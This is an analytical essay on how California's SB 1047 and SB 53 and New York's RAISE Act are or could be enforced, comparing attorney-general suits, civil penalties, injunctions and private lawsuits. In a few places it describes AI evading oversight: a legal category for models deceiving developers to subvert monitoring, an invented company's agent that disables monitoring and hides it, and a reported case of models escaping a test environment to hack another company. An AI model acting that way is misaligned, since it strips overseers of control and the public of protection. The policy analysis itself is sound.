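# How Frontier AI Safety Laws Should Be Enforced: Attorneys General, Civil Penalties and Private Lawsuits

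## Who can enforce frontier AI rules, and by what means

Frontier AI safety laws place special duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of these duties concern information. A developer must publish a safety framework (a document on how it assesses and limits the gravest risks of its models), describe each new model on release, and report certain dangerous events to the government. These duties have little force until the law also specifies who may take a developer to court for breaking them, how early, and with what consequences. People who agree on the duties often disagree about how to enforce them.

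In the United States, the states have moved first. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an early bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). Its narrower successor, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 (law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

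### Frontier developers and catastrophic risk

These laws apply to few companies. Under SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (single arithmetic steps), including those used in later rounds of training. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York uses the same two thresholds, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Computing power is a stand-in for capability, since a developer can count operations in advance but learns what a model can do only after training it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimated that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, and noted a worry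 among critics that others will deliberately stay just below the thresholds.

These laws address catastrophic risk, which they define by both the size of the harm and how it comes about. The developer's activity must carry a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. The statute's wording requires both conditions, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* lists them as if either were enough, which would make the definition far wider.

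A model that defrauds ten thousand people of $1,000 each falls well outside the definition, because the $10 million loss is a hundredth of the $1 billion threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Because the definition concerns a risk, a duty based on it can bind a developer before anyone is hurt. The reporting duty, by contrast, applies to critical safety incidents. Both states recognize four kinds, three of which require that harm has already occurred, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth can occur without a victim. It covers a model that deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

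### Attorneys general, regulators and private plaintiffs

Every American state has an attorney general, who is its chief legal officer. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General; in the other seven, the governor, the legislature or the state supreme court chooses one. Attorneys general represent the state and its residents collectively, rather than individual clients. They sue in civil court on the state's behalf. Most also have criminal powers, but local district attorneys handle the vast majority of prosecutions, according to Open Casebook's *Criminal Authority and State Attorneys General*.

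An attorney general can investigate long before suing. The office can use subpoenas for documents, compelled testimony, and civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to hand over information, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. California's attorney general served OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued it on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). An attorney general also doesn't need a statute about AI to investigate. In 2024 the Texas attorney general investigated a healthcare AI company under the state's ordinary law against deceptive trade practices.

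The Mondaq article argues that attorneys general move faster than federal agencies, partly because elected officials have reason to respond to public alarm. That seems right, but the same incentive could lead them to favor newsworthy cases over routine ones, such as a late filing by a company that hasn't angered the public.

A specialist regulator watches one field all the time. It can write detailed rules, receive regular filings and hire people who understand the technology. Some regulators can also impose fines after their own hearing, without first going to court. New York will have a specialist regulator for frontier AI. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, and an office within that department will run the scheme, with the large developers sharing the cost. The office can fine a developer directly for failing to file a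 basic disclosure statement, but the attorney general still goes to court over breaches of the main safety duties.

A private plaintiff is a person or company that sues on its own behalf, usually over a loss it has suffered. Private plaintiffs normally cannot force a developer to produce documents until they have filed a case, and they need not weigh the public interest, but they can sue without an agency's budget or permission. *Private right of action shouldn’t be a yes-no proposition*, an article on privacy law from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), gives the usual reasons for allowing private lawsuits: regulators are short of resources and leave many violations unaddressed, and some come to serve the industry they oversee, which political scientists call capture.

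### The legal instruments

A civil penalty is money that a lawbreaker pays to the state, whether or not anyone was harmed. Nolo's *Civil Penalties (Civil Fines) Definition* gives the example of a penalty for failing to obtain a building permit. The builder owes it even if the building is sound. Damages compensate an injured party for a loss, so if the work cracks a neighbor's wall, the builder pays the neighbor for the wall.

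An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The federal Food and Drug Administration can seek one over food that may be contaminated, according to LSU Law Center's *Statutory Causes of Action*. A fine alone would not take the food off the shelves.

A private right of action is a clause in a statute that lets people other than the government sue over violations. For example, a federal law on emergency care lets patients sue a hospital in federal court for transferring them improperly. If a statute has no such clause, an injured person may still be able to sue for ordinary negligence, but must prove carelessness and loss under the general rules, and showing that the statute was violated is not enough by itself.

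A safe harbor protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Winston & Strawn's *What Is a Safe Harbor?* describes a well-known set of safe harbors in American copyright law. Under these, a website that hosts users' home videos can avoid liability for a copyrighted song in one of the videos if the website meets the statute's conditions.

### Three choices, and one invented developer

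Drafters of a frontier AI law have to decide who may sue, what must happen before they can, and what a court may order. *Limiting a Private Right of Action*, a Belfer Center paper on privacy legislation, argues that the choice of enforcer will determine the real shape of the law. The event that must come first, called the enforcement threshold, can be anything from a missed filing to imminent danger to actual harm. The threshold can vary by remedy, so a law could allow a civil penalty for any missed filing and reserve injunctions for imminent danger.

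A hypothetical company, Larkfield, promises in its safety framework that engineers will review the logs of its internal AI agents every day, but for three weeks nobody does. During those weeks, an agent switches off part of the company's monitoring and hides this. An engineer eventually notices, Larkfield shuts the agent down, and nobody outside the company suffers any loss.

Suppose that SB 53 applies and that Larkfield took in $800 million last year. It has failed to comply with its own framework, so the attorney general, and nobody else, may seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Larkfield must also report the agent's deception within 15 days, provided that the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. (Larkfield is the first to judge whether it does.)

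If Larkfield's revenue were only $300 million, SB 53 would not require it to have a framework, so skipping the reviews would not violate the statute. Larkfield would still have to report the incident, but it would not face a penalty under SB 53, because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. If it had never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would not be a frontier developer and would not have to report the incident to the state.

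The design choices matter as much as the definitions, even for the $800 million company. Under narrow enforcement, only the attorney general may sue, and only over violations that have caused grave harm or imminently threaten it. The state could not sue Larkfield under this design, because nobody was hurt and the danger has passed. Adding a private right of action limited to injured people would make no difference here. But if the agent had wiped a customer's files, that right would let the customer recover damages for a loss far too small to count as grave. A regulator with inspection powers might have asked for the review records in the first week.

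The effect of enforcement also depends on the remedy. The enforcement clause of SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, so under it Larkfield could pay the penalty and keep neglecting its logs until the next suit. Where injunctions are available, a judge could order Larkfield to resume the reviews and submit proof every month. A safe harbor could excuse Larkfield altogether if an approved auditor had certified its procedures beforehand.

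### Why rare, very large harms make the timing hard

For most accidents, imposing liability after the harm works fairly well. A court can see what happened and how much damage it did. A company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it can use knowledge of its own systems that no official has. Car crashes, for example, are frequent enough for insurers and courts to learn which drivers and designs are dangerous.

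Catastrophes provide no such record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and a careless one has a 2-in-1,000 chance. The carelessness costs the public an average of $10 million a year. Yet the careful developer has a 98% chance of going twenty years without a disaster, and the careless one has a 96% chance, so their records will almost certainly look the same. A law that penalizes companies only after harm occurs will nearly always leave the careless one unpunished. If the disaster does happen, the company may have much less than $10 billion to pay for it, and no payment can bring back the people killed.

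Officials who act earlier face the same lack of evidence. To stop the careless developer in year three, an official has to identify it without a history of disasters to check the judgment against, and each mistake burdens a company that would have hurt nobody. Requiring approval before release multiplies those mistakes across every model. Brookings describes SB 53 as a middle course between advance approval and liability after the event, in which developers disclose how they test and monitor their models and the state gathers evidence for later rules. Disclosure makes violations easier to prove, since it is easy to establish that a document is missing. Judging how much danger the missing document signals is much harder, and a good part of the disagreement over enforcement stems from that difficulty.

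### Four positions and five disputed points

Supporters of narrow enforcement want the attorney general to sue only when a violation has caused grave harm or is about to, so that the state does not punish developers based on guesses about risk. Supporters of routine fines want civil penalties for every serious breach of a transparency duty, even if it causes no harm, because people outside the company would rely on the disclosures to see a danger coming. Others would rely on lawsuits by people who are harmed, because they expect victims to pursue cases that public officials lack the money or the will to bring. Advocates of standing supervision want auditors and specialist regulators to examine developers continuously because, they argue, courts get involved late and know little about the technology.

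Five points of fact and judgment divide them:

1. How large a penalty must be before it changes a developer's conduct. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's income. If sums of that order do not deter, the case for routine fines has to rest on something other than the money.
2. What enforcers have done with similar powers in older fields, environmental and privacy law above all. Each camp assumes that its preferred enforcer will actually act.
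3. How much an authority can learn about a model before it does harm, when most of the evidence is inside the company. Narrow enforcement depends on this as heavily as supervision does, because nobody can act on an imminent danger without knowing of it.
4. Whether the laws now on the books, and the rival designs, would reach a real event. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as recounted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).
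5. How much general law already covers. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and courts can stop a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a community. The more such law can do against a reckless developer, the less a narrow AI statute leaves unpunished, and the less certainty it gives to developers who hoped that the statute would be the whole of their exposure.

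## The case for waiting until harm or imminent danger

California's SB 1047 came closer than any other bill to narrow enforcement, which makes the state wait for grave harm or imminent danger. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. Its enforcement clause changed a lot in the last weeks before passage, partly at the request of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

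SB 1047 required more than disclosure. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, and it aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol (the bill's name for a safety framework) and build the ability to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Enforcing that ban required someone to decide which risks were unreasonable, and much of the dispute over early enforcement was about who would decide and when.

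### The bill before August 2024

The 3 July version in the California Legislature's *Bill Text* allowed the attorney general to seek a civil penalty for any violation from 2026 onward, even if it caused no harm. The maximum penalty did not depend on the size of the harm. It was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, based on the market price of cloud computing at the time of training. A developer that had used $100 million of computing power faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a developer that had used $1 billion, the limits were $100 million and $300 million.

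Injunctions were harder to get. A judge could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Government Operations Agency. The Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications of compliance, advised the attorney general on possible violations, issued standards and best practices, drafted model jury instructions for trials under the act, and charged fees to cover its costs. The developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign each certification under penalty of perjury, so a deliberate lie could have led to prosecution.

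### Anthropic's proposal

In a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. The company wanted to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Developers would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

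Anthropic would have let the state act before harm in three situations:

- The developer had failed to develop, publish or implement a protocol.
- The developer had made materially false statements about its protocol.
- There was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

The word "implement" makes Anthropic's proposal wider than it first appears. A company that publishes a promise and then ignores it has failed to implement its protocol. Larkfield, the invented developer whose engineers skipped three weeks of log reviews, would therefore have been open to suit even though the lapse hurt nobody outside the company. Elsewhere in the letter, Anthropic described early enforcement as limited to "honesty and transparency", which suggests a narrower duty to publish and not to lie.

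### What the August amendments changed

Wiener accepted some of Anthropic's requests, and the Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this change was meant to answer concerns about "premature enforcement". The amendments also removed the perjury clause, so developers would instead send the attorney general a plain "statement of compliance". They removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its work on computing thresholds and safety guidance to the Government Operations Agency, which also gained the power to make binding rules for auditors.

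The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept the same percentages. A violation could have led to a penalty even if it injured only one person or damaged only one building, so on this point too SB 1047 was looser than pure narrow enforcement. The bill did not define "imminent", so it would have been largely up to the courts to decide what the word covered.

A few smaller penalties did not depend on harm. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators that failed to do so, and auditors who knowingly or recklessly broke the audit rules, faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for a set of related violations. The bill applied the existing penalty in California's Labor Code to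 retaliation against whistleblowers.

### What the attorney general could still do before harm

Accounts of the amended bill conflicted on whether the state had to wait for harm before going to court. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047*, wrote that the attorney general could sue a developer only after a model had caused harm. They had founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and thought the technology lobby had gutted the bill. Consumer Watchdog, another advocacy group, believed even injunctions would have to wait for a catastrophic event. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe but could still ask a company to stop a dangerous operation. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* attached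 the harm condition to fines and listed injunctions separately, without it.

The final text supports the sponsors. It let the attorney general sue over any violation. The harm condition applied to penalties against developers, while a separate clause allowed injunctions and declaratory relief (a formal court ruling on whether a party has broken the law) without mentioning harm. The attorney general could also recover legal costs.

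Anthropic read the bill the same way. In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the attorney general kept broad authority to enforce the whole bill by injunction before any harm, and called this "a vector for overreach". The critics' reading is hard to sustain when the sponsors and a company that wanted weaker powers agreed on what the clause allowed. The critics were right, however, that a developer could no longer face a civil penalty without harm or imminent danger.

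The amendments had in effect swapped the conditions on the two remedies. The table shows what the state could have done about a violation that had caused no harm and posed no imminent danger.

| Violation | Bill of 3 July | Anthropic's proposal | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety protocol | Penalty, no injunction | State may act | Injunction, no penalty |
| Protocol exists, developer ignores it | Penalty, no injunction | State may act | Injunction, no penalty |
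| Developer follows its protocol, but the protocol is too weak | Penalty, no injunction | State may not act | Injunction, no penalty |

It is less clear how useful the injunctions would have been. According to Calvin, California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a standard he described as high but possible to meet. A missing document might not have met it. In Larkfield's case, the attorney general could have asked a judge to order the log reviews. But if the company had already resumed them, the judge would have had little left to order, and the company would not have been fined for the three weeks it missed.

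### Unsettled science and reasonable experiments

Anthropic's main argument for waiting was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company said was the industry's first, was less than a year old in July 2024. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting it, yet they still found many ambiguities when they applied it to their first product launch. State officials with no experience of building frontier models would presumably do worse. Their mistakes would also spread further than a single developer's, because an official standard binds every developer. Anthropic warned that rules written too early could lock the industry into poor practices.

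But some harms are irreversible, and the science may settle too late to prevent them. Eleveld and Jaisimha compared the amended bill to a law that holds an oil company accountable for careless offshore drilling only after a disastrous spill. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that lawmakers will almost certainly be too late if they wait for concrete harms before regulating frontier AI.

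Anthropic's own estimates make this objection more pressing. In its August letter, the company said that serious misuse of AI in areas such as biology and cyberattacks might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules might start to make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. Serious misuse could therefore easily become possible before detailed rules are in place.

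A defender of waiting can reply that narrow enforcement has an exception for imminent danger, so the state need not wait for deaths. They can add that acting early on a mistaken theory of safety would not prevent irreversible harm either, and could tie up a company's best safety engineers in useless paperwork. Both points are fair, but the exception only helps if the attorney general hears of the danger in time. Under SB 1047, much of the warning would have come from the developers themselves, who would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anyone who argues from unsettled science also now has to show that the field is still as immature as it was in 2024, because the first two of Anthropic's two to three years ended in August 2026.

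A related worry was that early suits would punish reasonable experiments. Anthropic wanted "iteration and experimentation". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in early August that the bill would hinder innovation and create arbitrary obstacles for the industry. Suppose that one developer tests its model for dangerous abilities by paying biologists to question it, while another uses automated tests, and nobody knows which method is better. If an official fines the second developer because experts are the usual choice, nobody will learn whether automated tests work better.

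The August amendments eased this worry by lowering the standard. Instead of a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill now required only that the developer take reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence cases. But the final bill also directed courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with similarly powerful models. With so few companies in the industry, that comparison could still push a developer with an unusual approach toward its rivals' practices.

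But many violations are broken promises rather than experiments. Larkfield left its logs unread after promising to read them, and a court can establish that without a theory of AI safety. If the law protects such a company until somebody gets hurt, the public has to rely on precautions that the company may not be taking. Anthropic accepted this point when it put the failure to implement a protocol on its list.

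Those who favor a stricter form of waiting might answer that companies will promise less if the state can sue over every broken promise. SB 1047 partly prevented this because each protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them, though a developer could still have written an undemanding protocol. Even so, this answer seems weaker than the objection. Although the case for experiments is a good reason to keep officials away from the contents of a protocol, it does little to justify excusing a developer that ignores its own.

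### An agency with a broad mandate

Anthropic also objected to the Frontier Model Division. It called the new agencies' mandate broad yet vague, and said many people reasonably feared that the Division, depending on its opinions or political agenda, might harm startups and independent developers as well as the largest companies. This fear had some basis, because the same office would have written the standards, advised the attorney general on possible violations, and proposed jury instructions. But Anthropic gave no example of an agency that had expanded in this way, and its prediction can't be checked because the Division never existed.

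The Assembly committee's analysis was less concerned. It noted that the Division could revise the computing threshold only in line with scientific literature and widely accepted standards, that it could not change the $100 million cost threshold, and that the bill created no licensing regime. A further objection is that someone has to read the protocols. An attorney general's office has many other duties, and without a specialist agency the state might not notice a worthless protocol until it was preparing a lawsuit over the consequences.

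The final bill relied on private auditors to fill this gap. From 2026, each developer would have hired an outside auditor every year and published a redacted version of the report, and the attorney general could have asked for the full version. Audits would have only partly filled the gap, because developers would have chosen their own auditors, and as long as nobody was hurt or in imminent danger, even a damning report could have led only to a request for an injunction.

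Anthropic was also uneasy about the auditors. In August it pointed out that the Government Operations Agency could now make binding rules for them, and that they would have to assess whether developers had taken "reasonable care". It feared that the audits might bring back early enforcement if the state handled the rules badly. If that fear was justified, abolishing a separate agency did not solve the problem, because any audit system needs someone to decide what a good audit covers.

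### Leaving the method to the developer

The most attractive part of Anthropic's case was its account of deterrence. A developer that expects to pay heavily for a catastrophe can choose its own precautions and change them as its models change, without waiting for an agency to rewrite its rules. After a disaster, the state would only need to show that the developer's protocol had fallen short and helped cause it, and it could do this without knowing how to make a model safe.

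Anthropic added that this should appeal to honest skeptics of catastrophic risk, who could choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "at their own peril". But a skeptical developer that turns out to be wrong may lose its business, while most of the people who die will be outsiders who had no say in the choice. A penalty, however large, will also have little effect on executives who are sure they will never have to pay it. Deterrence therefore works best on developers that already take the risk seriously, which probably need it least.

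Another objection is that the developer may be bankrupt by the time it has to pay. SB 1047's financial threshold for counting a cyberattack as a critical harm was $500 million of damage, and a large attack could cost more than the company is worth. Any damage beyond the company's value costs its owners nothing, so liability gives them no further reason to be careful.

SB 1047 addressed one version of this problem. It would have required courts to look past the corporate structure of affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged that structure to avoid liability, and if it would prevent the state from recovering what it was owed. A rich parent company could not have escaped liability by putting its riskiest models in a subsidiary with no assets. The clause did not address independent developers that were too small to pay.

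For such a developer, the best reply is probably insurance. Anthropic listed insurance regulation, stronger liability and a system of private regulators among the ways to give companies a firm incentive to prevent catastrophes. An insurer that would have to cover a disaster has good reason to inspect the developer's precautions and charge more if they are poor. SB 1047 did not require developers to buy insurance. A state that did require it would be partly giving up on waiting for harm, since the insurer would check precautions beforehand, much as the Frontier Model Division was supposed to do.

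### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed to the amended version the next day by 30 to 9, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. Anthropic now thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. Other opponents still objected after the enforcement clause was narrowed, so early enforcement can't have been their only concern. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that no amount of fine-tuning could repair the bill. A letter of 19 August from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) in Congress acknowledged the amendments but still found "substantial problems" in the bill's underlying construct.

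It doesn't seem to have been the governor's problem either. In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He complained that the bill did not take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He also wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

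Newsom did not criticize the attorney general's powers. He agreed with Wiener on timing, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he wanted severe consequences for bad actors to be "clear and enforceable". His veto therefore does not support narrow enforcement, although his demand for better evidence partly resembles Anthropic's point about unsettled science. According to Legal Dive, Wiener replied that companies building a powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

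Anthropic later endorsed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, because it relied on disclosure and avoided what Anthropic called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

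## The case for fining developers who break transparency duties

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, but the attorney general does not have to wait for harm or imminent danger. A developer can be penalized for failing to produce a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaching its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act follows the same model.

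Under SB 53, the state can act earlier than under SB 1047, but it can collect much less money. In its 11 September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new enforcement scheme "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. That is true of the amounts, since SB 1047 allowed penalties of $10 million and more, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. But SB 53 allows the state to fine Larkfield, the invented company, for its unread logs, which the final version of SB 1047 did not.

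### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.

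Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a model, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses only internally, and the company must review it at least once a year.

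A large developer's transparency reports must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The public does not see these summaries.

Companies may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

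### The four violations

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that does any of the following:

- It fails to publish or send a required document, or the document does not comply with the act.
- It makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident as required.
- It fails to comply with its own safety framework.

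Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The act has no scale of severity and no method for counting violations. Larkfield's maximum penalty would be $1 million if a judge treated its three weeks of missed daily reviews as a single violation, or $21 million if the judge counted each of the 21 reviews separately.

The ban on false statements has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive told a reporter in the second week that engineers were reading the logs every day. If her head of security had wrongly assured her of this that morning, the exception would probably protect the company. If she had asked nobody, she might have been sincere, but a court could easily find her statement unreasonable. The exception covers only statements, so Larkfield would still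 have broken its framework whatever its executives believed.

The reporting duty covers four kinds of critical safety incident: a loss of control that injures or kills someone; a model's deception of its own developer; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; and theft of a model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury.

The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

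SB 53 also lets some employees sue if their company retaliates against them for whistleblowing. It protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues and wins can recover reasonable attorney's fees.

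The rules of proof favor the employee, who only has to show that the protected activity more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for other reasons. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

An engineer whose job was to check Larkfield's agents for dangerous behavior would probably qualify for this protection. But the engineer could sue only over how the company treated its staff. Only the attorney general could sue over the unread logs, and he or she might never have heard of them without the engineer.

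### What changed in the summer of 2025

Newspaper-length summaries of SB 53's history tend to reduce it to one cut, from a maximum penalty of $10 million to $1 million. The details are odder. In July, Senator Wiener agreed to a tiered scale, set out in the same committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of 16 July:

| Violation | Maximum under the July scale | Maximum in the final act |
|---|---|---|
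| Unknowing, with no material risk to life or of catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation free of charge | $1 million |
| Knowing, with no such risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with such a risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The legislature therefore lowered the maximum penalty only for repeat offenders who knowingly created serious danger, and raised it a hundredfold for honest mistakes that endangered nobody. A court should still impose far less than $1 million for a late document, since the penalty depends on severity. But the change removed the fixed scale that gave companies certainty, along with the heaviest penalty for the worst conduct.

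The legislature also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The July text counted any theft of a model's weights as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. It also counted any deception of the developer outside a suitable test, whether or not it showed increased catastrophic risk, and any loss of control that damaged property. The July amendments added cases where a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time.

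The change on stolen weights may matter most. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model that can help design a biological weapon, the July text would have required the developer to report the theft within 15 days. Under the final act, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it results in death or injury, and by then a warning is much less useful.

Several other changes listed in the September analysis weakened the bill. The legislature dropped yearly independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. It removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the act does not protect an outside tester who finds something alarming. It also added the good-faith exception and redirected incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass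 them to other state agencies but does not have to.

Newsom signed the result on 29 September 2025.

### The RAISE Act after its amendment

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (New York Law Journal, 2025). Three weeks later, Senator Gounardes introduced a bill to replace its text, and the governor signed that bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The replacement repeats much of California's SB 53 almost word for word, including the four violations. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

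New York kept a much shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about the start date.

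For the four main violations under the amended act, the attorney general must bring a civil action, and the court decides the penalty. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can impose penalties itself, after notice and a hearing, only in connection with the disclosure statement that each large developer must file and the fee that it must pay toward the office's costs. Accounts of the act can leave the impression that the office will punish safety violations. Morrison Foerster's alert, for example, describes the office as overseeing the law's enforcement, though it also sets out the separate powers correctly.

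The disclosure statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, so it has little to do with safety. A company that fails to file it, or to correct false information in it, owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The office can also collect an amount equal to any unpaid fees. It could not fine Larkfield for hiding a critical safety incident, but it could pass what it knew to the attorney general.

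The office's power to make rules may matter more than its fines. It can consider new reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, whereas California's agencies would mostly have to ask the legislature for them. The table compares the two laws as they now stand.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
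| Who sues over the four main violations | Attorney general only | Attorney general; no private right of action |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Fines by an agency | None | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees, for disclosure statements and fees only |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
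| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes, with a right to sue | None in the act |

Like SB 53, New York's act has no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident or publish basic facts about its models.

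### The argument for disclosure first

The reasoning behind SB 53 came from a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argued that developers know the most about their models' abilities and dangers, and that lawmakers will make better rules if developers share this knowledge.

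The report's cautionary example was the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. If cigarette companies had been required to publish their research, officials could have warned smokers without first knowing how to make a safe cigarette. Frontier AI is similar in one respect. The state can ask each company what it has found and what it is doing about it, even if nobody yet knows which precautions work best.

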